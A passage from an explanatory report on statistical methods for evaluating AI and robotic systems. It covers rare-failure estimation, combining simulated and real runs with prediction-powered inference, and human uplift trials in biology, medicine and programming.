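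A release can be unsafe even when the worst query is unlikely to produce a harmful answer. If users send 100,000 queries and each has a one in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%. Jones and colleagues also forecast this total risk from 1,000 test queries, and their forecasts were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

They suggest the method could extend to billions of queries with only slightly more extrapolation. This seems optimistic, because going from a thousand queries to a billion is a millionfold increase, and they tested increases of at most about a thousandfold. They also assume that users' queries resemble the test queries, but an attacker will change tactics after a refusal.

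*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) applies importance sampling to language models, drawing answers from a distribution that makes harmful ones more common. A language model assigns a probability to every word it produces, so researchers can calculate the true probability of an answer exactly, which nobody can do for a traffic situation. But the paper warns that the weights can become extreme or the estimate badly wrong if the sampler rarely produces some kinds of harmful answer. The probabilities apply only to given prompts, so researchers still need to know how often people will send those prompts.

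### Situations missing from the simulator

A simulated failure rate depends on P(x), the assumed frequency of each situation, and this is the strongest reason to doubt it. If sharp cut-ins happen on one drive in 2,000 instead of the assumed one in 10,000, the estimated crash rate in the invented example is five times too low. A situation missing from the simulator has an assumed probability of zero, so no sampler will draw it. If nobody in a traffic model crosses outside a crosswalk, the estimated crash rate leaves out crashes like the one in Tempe.

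Developers can fit the frequencies to recorded traffic, as both motorway studies did. This works well for common behaviour, but dangerous situations are rare in recordings too. If 20,000 recorded drives contain two sharp cut-ins, the 95% interval for their frequency runs from about one in 83,000 to one in 2,800. The crash rate could therefore be from 0.12 to 3.6 per million, and a simulation error of 10% is small by comparison. A situation that never appears in those recordings could still happen as often as once in 6,700 drives. If the car crashed in 1% of such cases, that would add 1.5 crashes per million drives, which is more than the original estimate.

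Developers can also **test how sensitive the estimate is** to the assumed frequencies. Importance sampling makes this easy, because they can put new values of P(x) into the weights without repeating any runs. For example, if they can accept three crashes per million drives, the car passes as long as sharp cut-ins happen on fewer than one drive in 3,300. They can then check the recordings to see whether cut-ins are that rare, although two cut-ins in 20,000 drives would be too few to tell. This method can't reveal the effect of a situation that nobody simulated.

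The remaining option is to **limit the claim to the modelled conditions**. DNV recommends stating an upper limit on the failure rate together with the assumptions behind it, so that others can challenge them. Feng and colleagues, for instance, modelled road layouts and moving vehicles but not weather or roadworks, so their estimates apply to traffic without either.

A safety claim limited to the modelled conditions is more honest, but developers still have to estimate how often the car will leave those conditions. A company can keep its cars off the road in snow, but it can't prevent every unexpected obstacle. If the simulator covers 99.9% of drives and the crash rate on those drives is one in a million, the remaining 0.1% could still contribute up to 1,000 crashes per million drives. The developers would reduce their uncertainty far more by studying those unusual drives than by simulating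 more of the others.

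## Combining a few real runs with many simulated ones

Suppose a robot succeeds in 60% of 40 real runs and 66% of 2,000 simulated ones. Simply pooling the runs gives 1,344 successes in 2,040, or 65.9%, with a 95% interval from about 64% to 68%. Because 98% of the runs were simulated, the pooled rate is almost the same as the simulated rate. If the simulator overstates the robot's success rate by ten points, the pooled rate is nearly ten points too high, and the narrow interval does not reflect that error.

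A simulator's error can differ between policies, so a team has to measure it for the policy being tested and can't subtract one fixed error from every result. *PrimeSim* (2026) compared a world model with a conventional simulator on eight policies. The two sets of success rates had a correlation of 0.91, but the world model underrated the three best policies by 12 to 18 points, while its average error over all eight was about 8 points.

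### Correcting the simulated average

Let Y be the real result of a run and F the simulated result in the same situation, each 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Y always equals F + (Y − F), so the average of Y is the average of F plus the average of the difference. The team can estimate the average of F from thousands of cheap simulated runs, and the average difference from paired runs:

estimate = (1/N) × Σ F (over N further simulated runs) + (1/n) × Σ (Y − F) (over n paired runs)

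*Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) gave this method its name. The method was meant for research in which predicting something with a machine-learning model takes much less effort than measuring it. For example, people might classify a few hundred pictures of galaxies while a model classifies the rest.

In the robot example, the team repeats its 40 real situations in the simulator, and the robot succeeds in 70% of them. The estimate is 66% + (60% − 70%) = 56%.

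The estimate of 56% is lower than both the real 60% and the simulated 66%. In simulation, the robot succeeded in 70% of the 40 paired situations and 66% of the 2,000 others, which suggests that the 40 were slightly easier than usual. The correction takes those four points off the real result. A constant error in the simulator doesn't affect the estimate. If every simulated success rate were 20 points higher, the 66% and the 70% would both rise by 20 and the estimate would still be 56%.

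### How well the simulator must predict each run

The corrected estimate is right on average, but it isn't always more precise than the real runs alone. Its variance is

Var(F)/N + Var(Y − F)/n

With many simulated runs the first term almost disappears. What remains depends on how much the real-minus-simulated difference varies from one situation to the next. Suppose the 40 pairs came out like this:

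| | Simulated success | Simulated failure |
|---|---|---|
| **Real success** | 22 | 2 |
| **Real failure** | 6 | 10 |

The variance of Y is 0.24 and the variance of the difference is 0.19. The bell-curve approximation gives a 95% interval of 45% to 75% for the real runs alone and 42% to 70% after the correction. The 2,000 simulated runs therefore add about as much information as nine more real runs would.

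The correlation ρ between real and simulated results, here 0.58, determines the gain:

Var(Y − F) = σ_Y² + σ_F² − 2ρσ_Yσ_F

If the two variances are equal, this is 2σ²(1 − ρ), which is smaller than σ² only if ρ is above 0.5. Below that, the simulator adds more noise than it removes, and the team would do better to ignore it.

The team can avoid most of this loss by giving the simulated results a weight w between 0 and 1:

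estimate = real average + w × (average of further simulated runs − simulated average on the pairs)

A weight of 1 gives the plain form again, and a weight of 0 ignores the simulator. Statisticians call F a control variate when it is used this way, because it is easier to obtain than Y and tends to rise and fall with it. With unlimited simulated runs, the best weight is ρσ_Y/σ_F, which multiplies the variance by 1 − ρ². In the example, the best weight is about 0.6, the estimate becomes 57.6%, and the interval runs from 45% to 70%. This is about as precise as an estimate from 60 real runs without the simulator, though it uses only 40.

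With equal variances and unlimited simulated runs, a team would need this many pairs to match 100 real runs without simulation:

| Correlation | Plain form | Best weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 100 |
| 0.3 | 140 | 91 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 75 |
| 0.7 | 60 | 51 |
| 0.9 | 20 | 19 |

*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) reverses this calculation so that researchers can work out in advance how many expensive measurements they need. For example, distinguishing a 50% success rate from a 70% one takes about 90 real runs of each policy without simulation, but about 46 with it if the correlation between simulated and real results is 0.7 for both policies.

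These correlations are between individual runs of one policy, whereas simulator developers usually report correlations between the average scores of several policies. A simulator can rank policies almost perfectly and still be poor at predicting whether a particular policy will drop a particular cup, so a published correlation of 0.9 doesn't imply a saving of 81%.

### The cost of choosing the weight

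*PPI++* (2023) introduced the adjustable weight to prediction-powered inference and describes the resulting estimate as never worse than one from real data alone. This holds when there are many pairs. With only a few, the team has to estimate the weight from the same scarce data, and a poor estimate adds noise.

Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, calculated when the method starts to help. If results follow a bell curve and predictions are unlimited, the correlation must be above 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of pairs. This threshold is 0.16 for 40 pairs and 0.24 for 20, which isn't very demanding. For four pairs, the number of live tests in the US Navy's plan for the USS America, it is 0.71.

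Mani and colleagues also found that using the same pairs to choose the weight and calculate the error tends to make the confidence interval too narrow. The usual remedy is to split the pairs in half, choose a weight on each half, apply it to the other, and average the two results. For 40 pairs, this raises the required correlation to 0.24. They note that survey statisticians already had equivalents of both the plain and the weighted form, which they used to combine a small survey with information about everyone they hadn't surveyed.

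### SureSim: 60 pairs on a robot arm

Badithela and colleagues applied the plain form to a robot arm and called the method SureSim. They collected about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and used software to make a 3D model of each from a single photograph. They placed the models in a simulated copy of their laboratory, with the same cameras and a scan of the real background. For the additional simulated runs, they used about 2,100 other objects from an existing library.

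They tested two policies. The first was a diffusion policy, which produces movements by gradually refining random noise. It had learned from 200 demonstrations of putting a tomato on a plate, and the team wanted to know how well it handled other objects. The second was π0, a general-purpose policy, which they had trained further to put seven kinds of object into a box. The team scored both policies with partial credit, such as half a point for grasping the object.

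A policy with random elements can succeed once and fail the next time from the same position, so the team used the same random seed in reality and simulation when pairing the runs. It also ran each simulated test from 20 slightly different positions within a two-centimetre square and averaged the scores, which made the simulated result steadier without more real runs.

For the diffusion policy, each pair was one object, with the real score averaged over five starting positions, so 60 pairs took 300 real runs. The correlation was about 0.7. Simulating 700 more objects reduced the average width of the 90% confidence interval from 0.187 to 0.16. The team reports that this saved over 25% of the real runs needed to reach that width without simulation.

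The difference between real and simulated scores had about half the variance of the real scores (0.054 against 0.104), which would suggest a saving of nearly 50%. The reported saving is smaller, probably because the team chose intervals that are valid for any number of runs. Such intervals have to allow for extreme values, and the difference can range from −1 to 1, while a real score can only range from 0 to 1.

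The tests of π0 show that the benefit can disappear when the starting positions change. Each pair now had a single real run, with a random object in one of four starting positions. The correlation was 0.59 and the saving was over 20%. When the team left out the fourth position, which was the hardest both in reality and in simulation, the correlation fell to −0.05 and no version of the method beat using the real runs alone. The real scores now averaged 98%, so they hardly varied, and the simulator couldn't predict the small variations that remained. The difference between real and simulated scores had twice the variance of the real scores, 0.029 against 0.014. The robot, the policy and the simulator hadn't changed, so a team can't treat the correlation as a fixed property of its simulator.

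### Sim2Val and its successor

For cars, the savings can be much larger. *Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used the weighted form, with a simulator that rebuilds recorded drives, to estimate a car's average closest distance to another vehicle at intersections. It combined 138 real recordings, each paired with a simulated version, with another 781 simulated drives. The correlation between real and simulated distances was 0.995, and the variance of the estimate fell by 83%. Without simulation, the same precision would have required 807 real recordings.

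With such a high correlation, the number of simulated runs becomes the limit. For N further simulated runs and n pairs, the variance falls to

1 − ρ² × N/(N + n)

of its original value. Even a perfect simulator can't make 138 pairs and 781 simulated drives worth more than 919 real ones, because the team has only seen 919 situations.

This was also a fairly easy test for the simulator. The same driving software controlled the car in both the recordings and the simulation, so the simulated car probably followed nearly the same path as the real one. New software that brakes or turns at different moments would take the car off the recorded path, where such reconstructions are less reliable.

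The method did little for a four-legged robot that had to walk at a commanded speed. Across 200 pairs, the correlation between real and simulated errors was only 0.07, so the variance fell by 0.3%. The researchers then trained a small model to predict the real error from the simulated one and the command. This raised the correlation to 0.62 but used up 50 of the pairs. The paper says the improvement would otherwise have required 38% more real tests, but this figure ignores the pairs used to train the model. Compared with using all 200 real runs and no simulator, the variance was at most 6% lower, equivalent to about 6% more tests.

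Badithela and colleagues criticise the confidence intervals in *Sim2Val*. On artificial data with a known average, these intervals sometimes contained that average less often than they should have, and the problem grew with the number of simulated runs. This happened in exactly the cases where they were narrower than SureSim's intervals. A team that wants a rough estimate may accept this, but an approval decision needs an interval that misses the true value no more often than its stated error rate.

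Both methods need pairs, which can be hard to make. To repeat a real block-stacking run in simulation, for instance, a team has to know exactly where the blocks were. Luo, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *X4Val*, replace the paired simulation with a neural network that looks at the starting scene and predicts the result. The network can learn from simulations, earlier versions of the policy or tests in another country. The team then applies it to many scenes from the intended conditions and corrects its average with a smaller number of measured results:

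estimate = average prediction over many scenes + average of (measured − predicted) over the measured runs

The team splits the measured runs into groups and predicts each group's results with a network trained on the other groups, so that no network is trained on the results used to correct it.

In one test, driving software trained on American recordings had to plan a path in German ones. Using the American results reduced the variance of the software's estimated average error by 15 to 20%. In another test, using results from five earlier versions of a driving policy to help evaluate a sixth reduced the variance by 38.4%. Neither test put the policy in control of a real car, and the second used a detailed simulation in place of the real environment. A further test, in which a real robot arm stacked blocks, used 100 real runs, 5,000 simulated ones and 200 photographs of starting positions,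 and it also reduced the variance.

In *Beyond Binary Success*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report a larger improvement. They tested the policy π0.5 on three separate sets of 20 paired runs, with 1,000 further simulated runs. The real runs alone gave success rates of 75%, 55% and 75%. The corrected estimates were 70%, 66% and 71%, closer to one another and to the 65% found in 300 real runs. The standard deviation between sets fell from 11.5 percentage points to 2.6.

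The simulated results seem too weakly correlated with the real ones to explain this improvement. They agreed in 41 of the 60 pairs, a correlation of only 0.32. With so weak a correlation, the plain form should make the estimates more variable, and even the best weight would reduce the standard deviation by only about 5%. The standard deviation for 20 runs should therefore have stayed near 10 points. Three sets are too few to measure a standard deviation reliably, so much of the improvement may be luck.

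### What the pairs have to represent

The paired situations must be a random sample of the conditions in which people will use the system. Suppose a simulator overstates a robot's score by 10 points in bright kitchens and 30 points in dim ones, and half of all kitchens are dim. The correct adjustment is to subtract 20 points. A team that does all its real runs in a bright laboratory will subtract only 10, so its estimate will be 10 points too high. The confidence interval won't reflect this error, because the pairs include no dim kitchens.

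Developers often break this rule for good reasons. Luo and colleagues acknowledge in *Sim2Val* that companies tend to collect recordings of interesting or dangerous situations. A team that chooses its real runs to be informative, as Liao and colleagues did with their robot arm, can't put the results directly into the formula either. It would need to know how likely it was to choose each situation and weight the results accordingly, as in importance sampling.

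The additional simulated runs must represent the same conditions as the paired runs. SureSim only approximately met this requirement, because its real objects were toys and its additional ones came from a library. In the first test of π0, the average simulated score was 82% on the paired objects and 77% on the additional ones, so the correction lowers the real average from 82.5% to about 78%. This is right if the library objects better represent what the robot will meet, but wrong if they are merely different. Badithela and colleagues say that the ideal would be to draw both groups at random from a large collection of real objects with matching 3D models, but that none exists yet.

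The system must also stay the same throughout. If a company updates the software after collecting its pairs, the old correction may no longer apply. The world model in *PrimeSim*, for example, underestimated policies by more as they improved, so a correction measured on an early version would be too small for a better one. *X4Val* can use old versions to help train its network, but the final correction still needs results from the new version.

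### Why rare failures are out of reach

Suppose a robot injures someone on one real run in 1,000 but only one simulated run in 2,000. A team does 200 paired runs and 100,000 further simulated ones. There is an 82% chance that none of the 200 real runs ends in an injury. If none of the paired simulated runs does either, every difference is zero and so the correction is zero. The estimate is then the simulator's rate of one in 2,000, with a small standard error, although the true rate is twice as high.

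The real runs provide much weaker evidence than this suggests. By the rule of three, 200 runs without an injury are compatible with an injury rate of up to 1.5%, which is 30 times the estimate. The ordinary formula doesn't show this uncertainty because every difference among the pairs is zero. The team would have to run about 10,000 pairs, and injure ten people, to get even ten real injuries in the data.

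The rarer the failures, the more accurate a simulator has to be to help. *Prediction-Powered Inference* calculates that if half of all outcomes are failures, the plain form of the method helps as long as the predictions are wrong less than 25% of the time. If a tenth are failures, the limit is about 9.5%. For rarer failures, by the same calculation, the limit is close to the failure rate. A simulator of a car that crashes once in a million drives would have to be wrong on fewer than about one drive in a million, and nobody could check that without millions of real drives.

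Teams can instead measure something that varies on every run, such as the closest distance to another vehicle. *Sim2Val* shows that they can estimate the average of this measure very precisely. But the average can improve while crashes become more common. For instance, an update might make the car keep a larger gap in ordinary traffic but stop it recognising white lorries. Luo and colleagues stress that estimating averages is only one part of validation, and that teams must separately measure extreme outcomes and test for known kinds of failure.

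### Simulating first and confirming afterwards

Most teams do something simpler, developing and testing a system in simulation and then doing a few real runs to confirm that it works. *A Survey of Deep Learning Applications to Autonomous Vehicle Control* (2019) describes simulation as a first step that can reduce the amount of field testing but not replace it. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robots and other machines controlled by AI, also recommends real checks for the cases where the simulator's predictions are least certain.

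Running many simulations before a few real trials makes sense for development. Simulation eliminates hopeless designs cheaply, and a handful of real runs can expose a gross fault that the simulator doesn't reproduce, such as a gripper that doesn't receive its commands. The combination is much weaker as evidence of a success rate. Suppose a robot succeeds in 95% of 2,000 simulated runs and then in all ten real ones. The real runs don't confirm the 95%, because ten successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%. They do favour 95% over 80%, since a robot with an 80% success rate would pass all ten only about 11% of the time, but they are too few to distinguish 95% from 90%.

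Screening in simulation also affects which systems get real runs. If a team simulates 20 policies and keeps only the highest scorer for real runs, that policy may be one that exploits a flaw in the simulator. The real runs give it a fair second test, but they can't show whether one of the 19 rejected policies would have done better. Giving a few of the rejected policies some real runs would help to show whether the screening is rejecting good ones.

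A team can get more out of its confirmation runs at little extra cost by drawing the ten situations at random from the intended conditions, instead of picking convenient ones, and repeating them in the simulator. Ten pairs are too few for a useful correction unless real and simulated results are highly correlated, but the team can keep adding pairs as long as the software version stays the same. Checks aimed at the simulator's weak points are still worth doing, but the team should keep their results out of the average.

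## Trials with human participants

A team can repeat a robot trial by putting an apple back on the table, but repeating a trial with a human participant usually takes a new person, because the first can't forget an answer they have worked out. The new participant has to consent, turn up, stay until the end, and have the right amount of skill, which for some trials is none.

The cost depends mainly on how much time and skill the trial needs. Bean, Payne and colleagues paid 1,298 British adults £2.25 each, or about £2,900 in all, to work through medical scenarios online (*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, 2026). Becker, Rush and colleagues paid 16 expert programmers $150 an hour for about 490 hours of work, or roughly $74,000 (*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 2025). Hong, Kleinman and colleagues had 153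 novices come to a laboratory for four hours a day, five days a week, for eight weeks (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). The novices spent more than 22,000 hours there, so even at an assumed $20 an hour, their time alone would have cost about $450,000.

Dropouts can bias a comparison if struggling participants leave one group more often than the other. In the laboratory trial, 25 people dropped out or missed too many sessions, 13 with access to AI and 12 without. The researchers counted all 25 as failures in the main analysis. Bean and colleagues lost 101 people after assigning them to groups, and had to replace another 98 because the language models hadn't answered them.

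People also differ from one another much more than copies of a program do. In the laboratory trial, some participants hardly used the models, while the heaviest user exchanged 1.4 million tokens (words or parts of words) with them. A simulator would have to reproduce both this variation and the behavior of the average participant.

### Novices in a laboratory

Language models do well on written biology tests, raising the worry that they could help untrained people do dangerous laboratory work. Hong and colleagues tested whether the models help with the practical work. They randomly assigned 153 novices to two groups. 77 had the internet and the leading models of mid-2025, with the safety filters off, and 76 had the internet without AI. Everybody worked alone on five tasks, without instructions, and the staff who assessed the results didn't know who had used AI.

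Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the success rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it.

The trial was uninformative about this ratio because the tasks were much harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without, and the experts and skilled forecasters they surveyed predicted 27% and 12%. With only nine successes, the trial had about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds. Detecting a doubling of the success rate from 6.6% with the usual 80% power would take about 320 people per group, four times as many as took part.

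The trial rules out the large success rates that people had predicted. The exact 95% confidence interval for four successes in 77 ends at about 13%, so a prediction of 27% was clearly too high for these models and these novices. But if hardly anyone succeeds without AI, a model could double the success rate and still leave it low. Whether a low rate is reassuring depends on how many people might try.

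The researchers combined all five tasks in a Bayesian model that allows for differences in difficulty and ability. It estimates that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and gives an 85.5% probability that AI helps. An improvement of more than 2.6-fold is therefore unlikely, but AI could have no effect, slightly reduce the success rate, or double it. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing the results, and it assumes that performance on one task is informative about performance on the others.

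People with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the team monitored. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same people appear at every step, so a group with a few more able members would lead at most of them even if AI made no difference. For individual tasks, the estimated probability that AI helped people get further was between 81% and 96%.

Benchmark scores may have overstated the models' usefulness because novices can't easily recognise wrong answers or don't know what to ask. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because copying a physical technique is easier than following a description of it. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. Newer models and their users may both be more capable.

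### Developers' own trials

Anthropic argues that evaluations of biological risk should involve real people and compare a model with the most accessible alternative, the internet. Its trials measure "uplift", how much better people do with the model than without it. They are much smaller than the laboratory trial and test planning on paper.

The system card for Claude Opus 4, a report that Anthropic published with the model in May 2025, describes groups of 8 to 10 people who had up to two days to write a plan, which outside specialists graded. The average score was 25% with the internet alone and 63% with Claude Opus 4, an uplift of 2.53 times. Anthropic had decided that an uplift of up to 2.8 times would be acceptable and that five times or more would add significant risk.

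This trial could detect a large difference with so few people because graded scores contain more information than a rare success. However, it couldn't measure the uplift precisely. Anthropic gives both averages a margin of plus or minus 13 percentage points. If these are 95% intervals, the uplift could be anywhere from about 1.4 to 4.4 times, so a result of 2.53 doesn't show that the true figure is below 2.8. Anthropic likewise said it couldn't rule out the level of risk that calls for its stricter safeguards, known as AI Safety Level 3.

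The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) lists this trial for Anthropic and none for Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek or Zhipu AI. According to Hong and colleagues, the few earlier studies of hands-on laboratory work were either very short or pilots with ten people or fewer.

### Medical advice for the public

Bean and colleagues tested how people use language models to decide what to do about symptoms. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache, and agreed on the right response to each. Participants had to name any relevant medical condition and choose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted health website.

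The team also gave the scenarios directly to the models, and later replaced the participants with simulated ones:

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| Simulated people using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |

The models could produce the correct answers, but using them didn't help people find those answers. People without a model did about as well as people with one at choosing the level of care, and their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times higher.

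Information got lost in both directions between users and models. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out necessary information, and only seven of those 16 users supplied more later. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, but users put one in their final answer only about half as often. The models also mentioned wrong conditions, and users were poor at telling which suggestions to believe.

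None of the participants was ill. A person with a real headache knows more about it than a written scenario includes and has a stronger reason to ask another question, but may also be too frightened to think clearly. It is hard to say whether these differences would make the results better or worse. Bean and colleagues used scenarios to protect participants, and suggest moving to more realistic conditions only once models do well in such tests.

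### Simulated users

For the simulated version, Bean and colleagues told GPT-4o to play a patient with no medical knowledge who consults another model. Each scenario ran ten times with each model, for 300 conversations. The simulated patients did better than real people and varied much less. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and model, either all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or none did.

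Simulated patients were also poor predictors of which scenarios real people would find difficult. The researchers fitted a line to the real and simulated scores for the ten scenarios. A slope of 1 would mean that a scenario 10 points easier for simulated patients was also 10 points easier for real ones. The slopes for the level of care were between 0.20 and 0.33, depending on the model. Those for naming conditions were between −0.17 and −0.01, which is effectively no relationship. Ten scenarios are too few to measure a slope precisely, but all six 95% intervals lie well below 1. Because the relationship is so weak, using simulated patients would hardly reduce the number of real participants a team needs.

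Two studies from 2026 found similar problems in tests of software agents. Both used τ-bench, in which an agent handles customer-service requests, usually from a simulated customer. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 language models with 451 people in the role of customer, using the same agent and the same 165 tasks. The simulated customers gave more information at the start, objected less when a conversation went wrong, and often rated the agent more favourably than people did.

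In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that an agent's success rate could change by up to nine percentage points depending on which model simulated the customer. A developer could therefore mistake a change of simulator for an improvement in the agent. The simulated customers made agents look worse than they were on hard tasks and better on moderately difficult ones, so subtracting a fixed amount wouldn't correct the scores. They also matched speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English less well, so testing might not reveal that an agent serves some customers badly.

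*Mind the Sim2Real Gap* still recommends simulated users for fast, repeatable experiments and broad comparisons between models. Using them seems reasonable for finding an agent's obvious faults. But simulated customers who state the whole problem at once and never get annoyed are easy to serve, so testers should confirm any claim about real users in trials with human participants.

### Many tasks for a few people

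Becker and colleagues at METR studied only 16 programmers, but together they completed 246 tasks. Each programmer listed real tasks from a software project they knew well, and the researchers randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). The programmers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still thought it had saved 20%, so a survey of the same people would have shown a speedup instead of a slowdown.

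This design compares each programmer with themselves, so it doesn't matter that some are much faster than others. If d programmers do m jobs each, half of them with AI, the standard error of the average effect is roughly

√[(τ² + 4σ²/m) / d]

where σ is the variation between one programmer's jobs and τ is the variation in AI's effect between programmers. In an invented example, σ is 60%, τ is 20 percentage points, and programmers' ordinary speeds vary by 50%, which matters only if each does a single job:

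| Programmers | Jobs each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 240 | 1 | 10.2 points |
| 16 | 15 | 9.2 points |
| 16 | 150 | 5.6 points |
| 160 | 15 | 2.9 points |

Sixteen programmers who do 15 jobs each give a slightly better estimate than 240 who do one each, and they are much easier to recruit. But extra jobs can't bring the standard error below 5 points, because AI may help these 16 more or less than it helps other programmers. With ten times as many programmers, the standard error falls below 3 points.

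The 16 participants were also unusual. They had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects had strict standards. Becker and colleagues say the result doesn't show that AI is useless in other settings, or that later models wouldn't speed up the same people.

### When people refuse to work without AI

In August 2025, METR began a larger trial with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten programmers who had taken part before, METR (2026) estimates that AI reduced task time by 18%, with an interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For the 47 new programmers, the estimate is a 4% reduction, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase.

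METR regards these estimates as unreliable, mainly because programmers avoided working without AI and less because of the sample size. More programmers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some jobs for the same reason. One wrote of avoiding any job that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Another completed none of the jobs for which AI was forbidden.

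Suppose a programmer has ten equally long jobs, and AI halves the time for three of them but makes no difference to the rest. Using AI would save 15% of the total time. If the programmer withholds those three jobs from the trial, it will measure no saving, however many such programmers take part.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to accept the rules. Some programmers now worked on something else while an agent did the job, so they found it hard to say how long the job had taken. METR believes AI was speeding programmers up more by early 2026 than a year before, but it calls its data very weak evidence of how much more.

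It is considering shorter and better-paid experiments, or giving everyone the same fixed tasks. Another option is to assign each programmer to work either always or never with AI. Programmers could then no longer withhold particular jobs, but those who dislike the idea of months without AI would be even less likely to join, and the trial would lose the advantage of comparing each programmer's work with and without AI.

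### 9,691 patients and 103 clinicians

A clinical trial can have thousands of participants and still be too small for what it needs to measure. In 2025, 16 clinics run by Penda Health in Kenya tested AI Consult, which uses GPT-4o to check a clinician's notes and warn of possible mistakes. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports on 9,691 patients and the 103 clinical officers who treated them. Clinical officers have a three-year diploma and see patients on their own.

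The researchers randomised the officers rather than the patients, because an officer who used the tool for only some patients might apply what they had learned from it to the others. Patients of the same officer tend to have similar results. Even if the correlation between those results were only 0.01, the roughly 9,300 patients in the main analysis would provide about as much information as 4,900 independent ones.

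Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose officers had AI and 2.0% of those whose officers didn't. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, however, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, with an interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. The result probably changed direction because the two groups were spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic treated 23% of the patients in the AI group but only 9% of the others. Comparing patients within clinics is fairer, and the raw percentages alone are weak evidence of AI's effect.

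Agweyu and colleagues conclude that the tool was safe and that any benefit is probably modest. The benefit can't be large in absolute terms, since only about 2% of treatments failed. Confirming a 23% reduction in the odds of failure would take about 13,000 patients per group, even if all their outcomes were independent.

Reviewers judged the recorded diagnosis, treatment plan and general thoroughness of the officers' notes to be better with AI. A trial that measured only the notes would have looked like a success, but better notes don't necessarily mean healthier patients. On the other hand, 14 days may be too short to show some benefits. An officer told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool had helped her notice signs of a heart defect in an infant. Missing the defect might not have counted as a treatment failure within two weeks.

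### Acting on small or outdated trials

People can draw opposite conclusions from a trial like the one with laboratory novices. Some may be reassured that AI made no significant difference and that participants succeeded far less often than experts had predicted. Safeguards on biology can also block legitimate researchers. If every inconclusive trial justified these safeguards, they might never be lifted, since few organisations can afford a conclusive trial.

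The case for precaution is that the trial didn't rule out a doubling of success rates, and that wrongly trusting a dangerous model could do much more harm than wrongly restricting a safe one. Anthropic took this approach when it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards. It hadn't shown that the model was dangerous enough to need them, but it couldn't rule this out. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* quotes Anthropic calling the decision a "precautionary and provisional action".

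Precaution seems the better default when the possible harm is this great. If an inconclusive result counted as reassurance, a company could get that result most easily by running a very small trial. A precautionary rule gives the company a reason to run a larger one. The company should also set its limit beforehand, as Anthropic did at 2.8 times. The laboratory trial's interval for a typical task ends at 2.62, just below that limit, although success in a laboratory and the score of a written plan are different measures.

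The same reasoning can justify using a tool before anyone has proved that it works. AI Consult costs about four cents per patient, and independent reviewers linked none of the 33 serious adverse events in the trial to it. A clinic could reasonably adopt it because it might help.

Age is a separate problem, because models change faster than researchers can run and publish a trial:

| Trial | When the researchers collected the data | Publication |
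|---|---|---|
| Bean and colleagues | August to October 2024 | February 2026 |
| Becker and colleagues | February to June 2025 | July 2025 |
| Agweyu and colleagues | April to July 2025 | Summer 2026 |
| Hong and colleagues | June to August 2025 | February 2026 |

By September 2026, Anthropic had judged that its model Claude Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, but "with some uncertainty" that it couldn't replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, agrees but notes that the evidence may come from fewer than ten experts, only three of whom assessed chemical weapons. It recommends more experts and independent checks. A trial of novices with mid-2025 models can't be used to test either judgment about Mythos 5.1, but its finding that 6.6%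 succeeded without AI could help researchers choose the size of the next trial.

However, an old result isn't always obsolete. The models in the medical study named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time when tested alone, so a newer model has little room to improve on that. If a newer model helps people more, it will probably be because it asks better questions or explains its answers more clearly, and researchers can find out whether it does only by testing it with people.

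## AI agents in simulated workplaces and networks

Software agents send emails, edit files and place orders, so testers have to give them somewhere to do these things. A typical sandbox has a task, a set of tools, an environment for the tools to act on, and a scorer. For example, the task might be to pay a supplier's invoice, in an environment made up of an imitation bank website, a folder of invoices, and another language model playing the manager. The agent opens a file, the sandbox returns the contents, and the agent uses them to choose its next step. When the agent stops, the scorer checks whether the right amount reached the right account.

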